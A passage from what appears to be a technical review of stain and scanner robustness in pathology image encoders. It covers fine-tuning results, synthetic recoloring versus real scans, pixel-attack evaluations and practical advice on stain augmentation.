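| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 70% | 90% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.60 | | 0.89 | 68% | 91% |
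| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 76% | 91% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 56% | 88% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 83% | 92% |
| Virchow | 0.82 | | 0.89 | 60% | 93% |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 70% | 90% |

Matching across scanners also improved, from 75–98% to at least 99% for every encoder. But these tests used the same tissue locations as the training, so they don't measure how well the encoders match new tissue. Some pairs also combined a new staining with two familiar scanners, or the reverse.

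The researchers selected versions using the same PathoROB index. They measured it every 50 steps and kept the earliest version within 0.007 of the best. All 21 selected versions came from steps 100 to 200 of a planned 500. Data from the PathoROB hospitals therefore influenced model selection, so a developer who builds on these encoders can't treat the CAMELYON hospitals as unseen laboratories.

Results on other benchmarks are more independent. Across 38 slide-level tasks from a public US collection, the average AUC rose for all seven encoders, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. On one large 32-class dataset from The Cancer Genome Atlas, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons and by an average of 5 points. The type of cancer in that collection can often be inferred from the contributing hospital, so the encoders may have lost a misleading shortcut, useful biological information, or both. The experiments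 can't show which. Calibration worsened for four of the seven encoders, so a developer who switches to a fine-tuned version needs to set the threshold again.

### Real scans or synthetic recolorings

SPECTRA doesn't establish whether training on real changes of scanner and stain works better than training on simulated ones. Its experiments vary the weighting of wrong candidates, the number of combinations per step and the size of the adapters, but never replace the matched scans with recolored copies.

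Either real scans or synthetic recoloring could give better results. Real scans include differences in focus, compression and color processing that the stain family can't reproduce. But PLISM's slides all come from one institution, and SPECTRA trained on only ten of its stainings, while a program can produce far more color variation. Recolored copies also show the same cells, whereas differently stained PLISM patches come from neighboring sections, so with PLISM the loss may teach the encoder to ignore real differences between cells.

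The closest study that uses synthetic changes is *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (2026). Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues trained a similar kind of adapter with strong image augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. They claim only that the features may be more robust. The size of their gain can't be compared with SPECTRA's because the training data and tests differ.

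A direct comparison would keep SPECTRA's loss, adapters and number of steps, and change only the second image of each pair. That image could be a real scan from another combination, a random recoloring of the first image, or a recoloring fitted to the real scan with the six stain parameters. If the fitted recolorings worked as well as the real scans, the stain family would be enough to replace the real scans in these pairs. The test should use new tissue from laboratories whose data were not used to choose the stopping point.

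### Fine-tuned encoders under pixel attacks

Filiot and colleagues also measured how much performance tumor and tissue classifiers lose when an attacker changes individual pixels. The loss shrank for all ten encoders, from 31.1 to 7.7 points for Virchow2 and by 2.7 to 12.5 points for the other nine. SPECTRA reduced the loss by roughly 6 to 9 points for all seven of its encoders, without training on attacked images.

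Training an encoder to ignore scanner and stain can also partly protect it against pixel noise, although neither kind of robustness guarantees the other. Encoders with larger gains in one did not consistently have larger gains in the other. Phikon-v2 had the largest increase in the PathoROB index among the ten encoders but one of the smallest improvements under attack, from 41.9 to 38.8 points. Virchow2 had the largest improvement under attack but one of the smallest increases in the index.

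The 7.7 reported for Virchow2 needs an independent check because Filiot and colleagues ran the attacks in mixed precision, which stores some numbers with fewer digits to save time. An attack follows the gradient of the loss, and rounding can turn a very small gradient into zero, so the attack can fail even when the encoder is vulnerable. SPECTRA attacked Virchow2 in full precision and measured a fall from 31.3 to 25.4 points, but it used a different fine-tuning method, so this doesn't prove that 7.7 is wrong. Repeating the attack in full precision on the encoder that Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned would show whether 7.7 is correct.

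None of these attacks searched for the worst-case stain change. Even if the value of 7.7 is correct, it does not measure how the classifier handles a slide with far too little hematoxylin.

### When to perturb stain color anyway

Stain jitter is most likely to help when training changes the encoder's weights, because the encoder can then learn from the recolored images. In the test with CLIP, jitter removed about a quarter of the errors even though the encoder had already been extensively pretrained. Fine-tuning can also make an encoder rely on the colors of a small local dataset, even if color changes had little effect on it before.

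With a frozen encoder, the developer should first compare several encoders on slides from a held-out laboratory and, if possible, add labeled training slides from other laboratories. Adding such slides helped several of the models Chai and colleagues tested. Recoloring is worth trying next if the classifier labels single patches, if all the training slides come from one laboratory, or if one hospital supplied most of the slides with a particular diagnosis. Storing features for four recolored versions of each patch along with the original takes five times as much computation for feature extraction, but the small model remains quick to train.

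Stored versions also make a simple form of worst-case training practical. Gradient ascent would require repeated forward and backward passes through the whole encoder. With ten stored recolorings, the program only has to run the small model on each and train on the one with the highest loss. For a slide-level task, it should use the same recoloring for every patch of a slide. Wölflein and colleagues had enough stored versions to try this, but they drew from them at random. The color changes still need to be kept modest.

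Recoloring test slides is useful with any encoder, whether or not the developer recolored the training slides. In the simulation with 306 classifiers, sensitivity differed widely among classifiers built on the same few encoders, and Schoenpflug and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own test. If a frozen classifier's predictions change when the hematoxylin varies within the range of clinical slides, the developer can try training on features from recolored slides or fine-tuning the encoder, then repeat the test.
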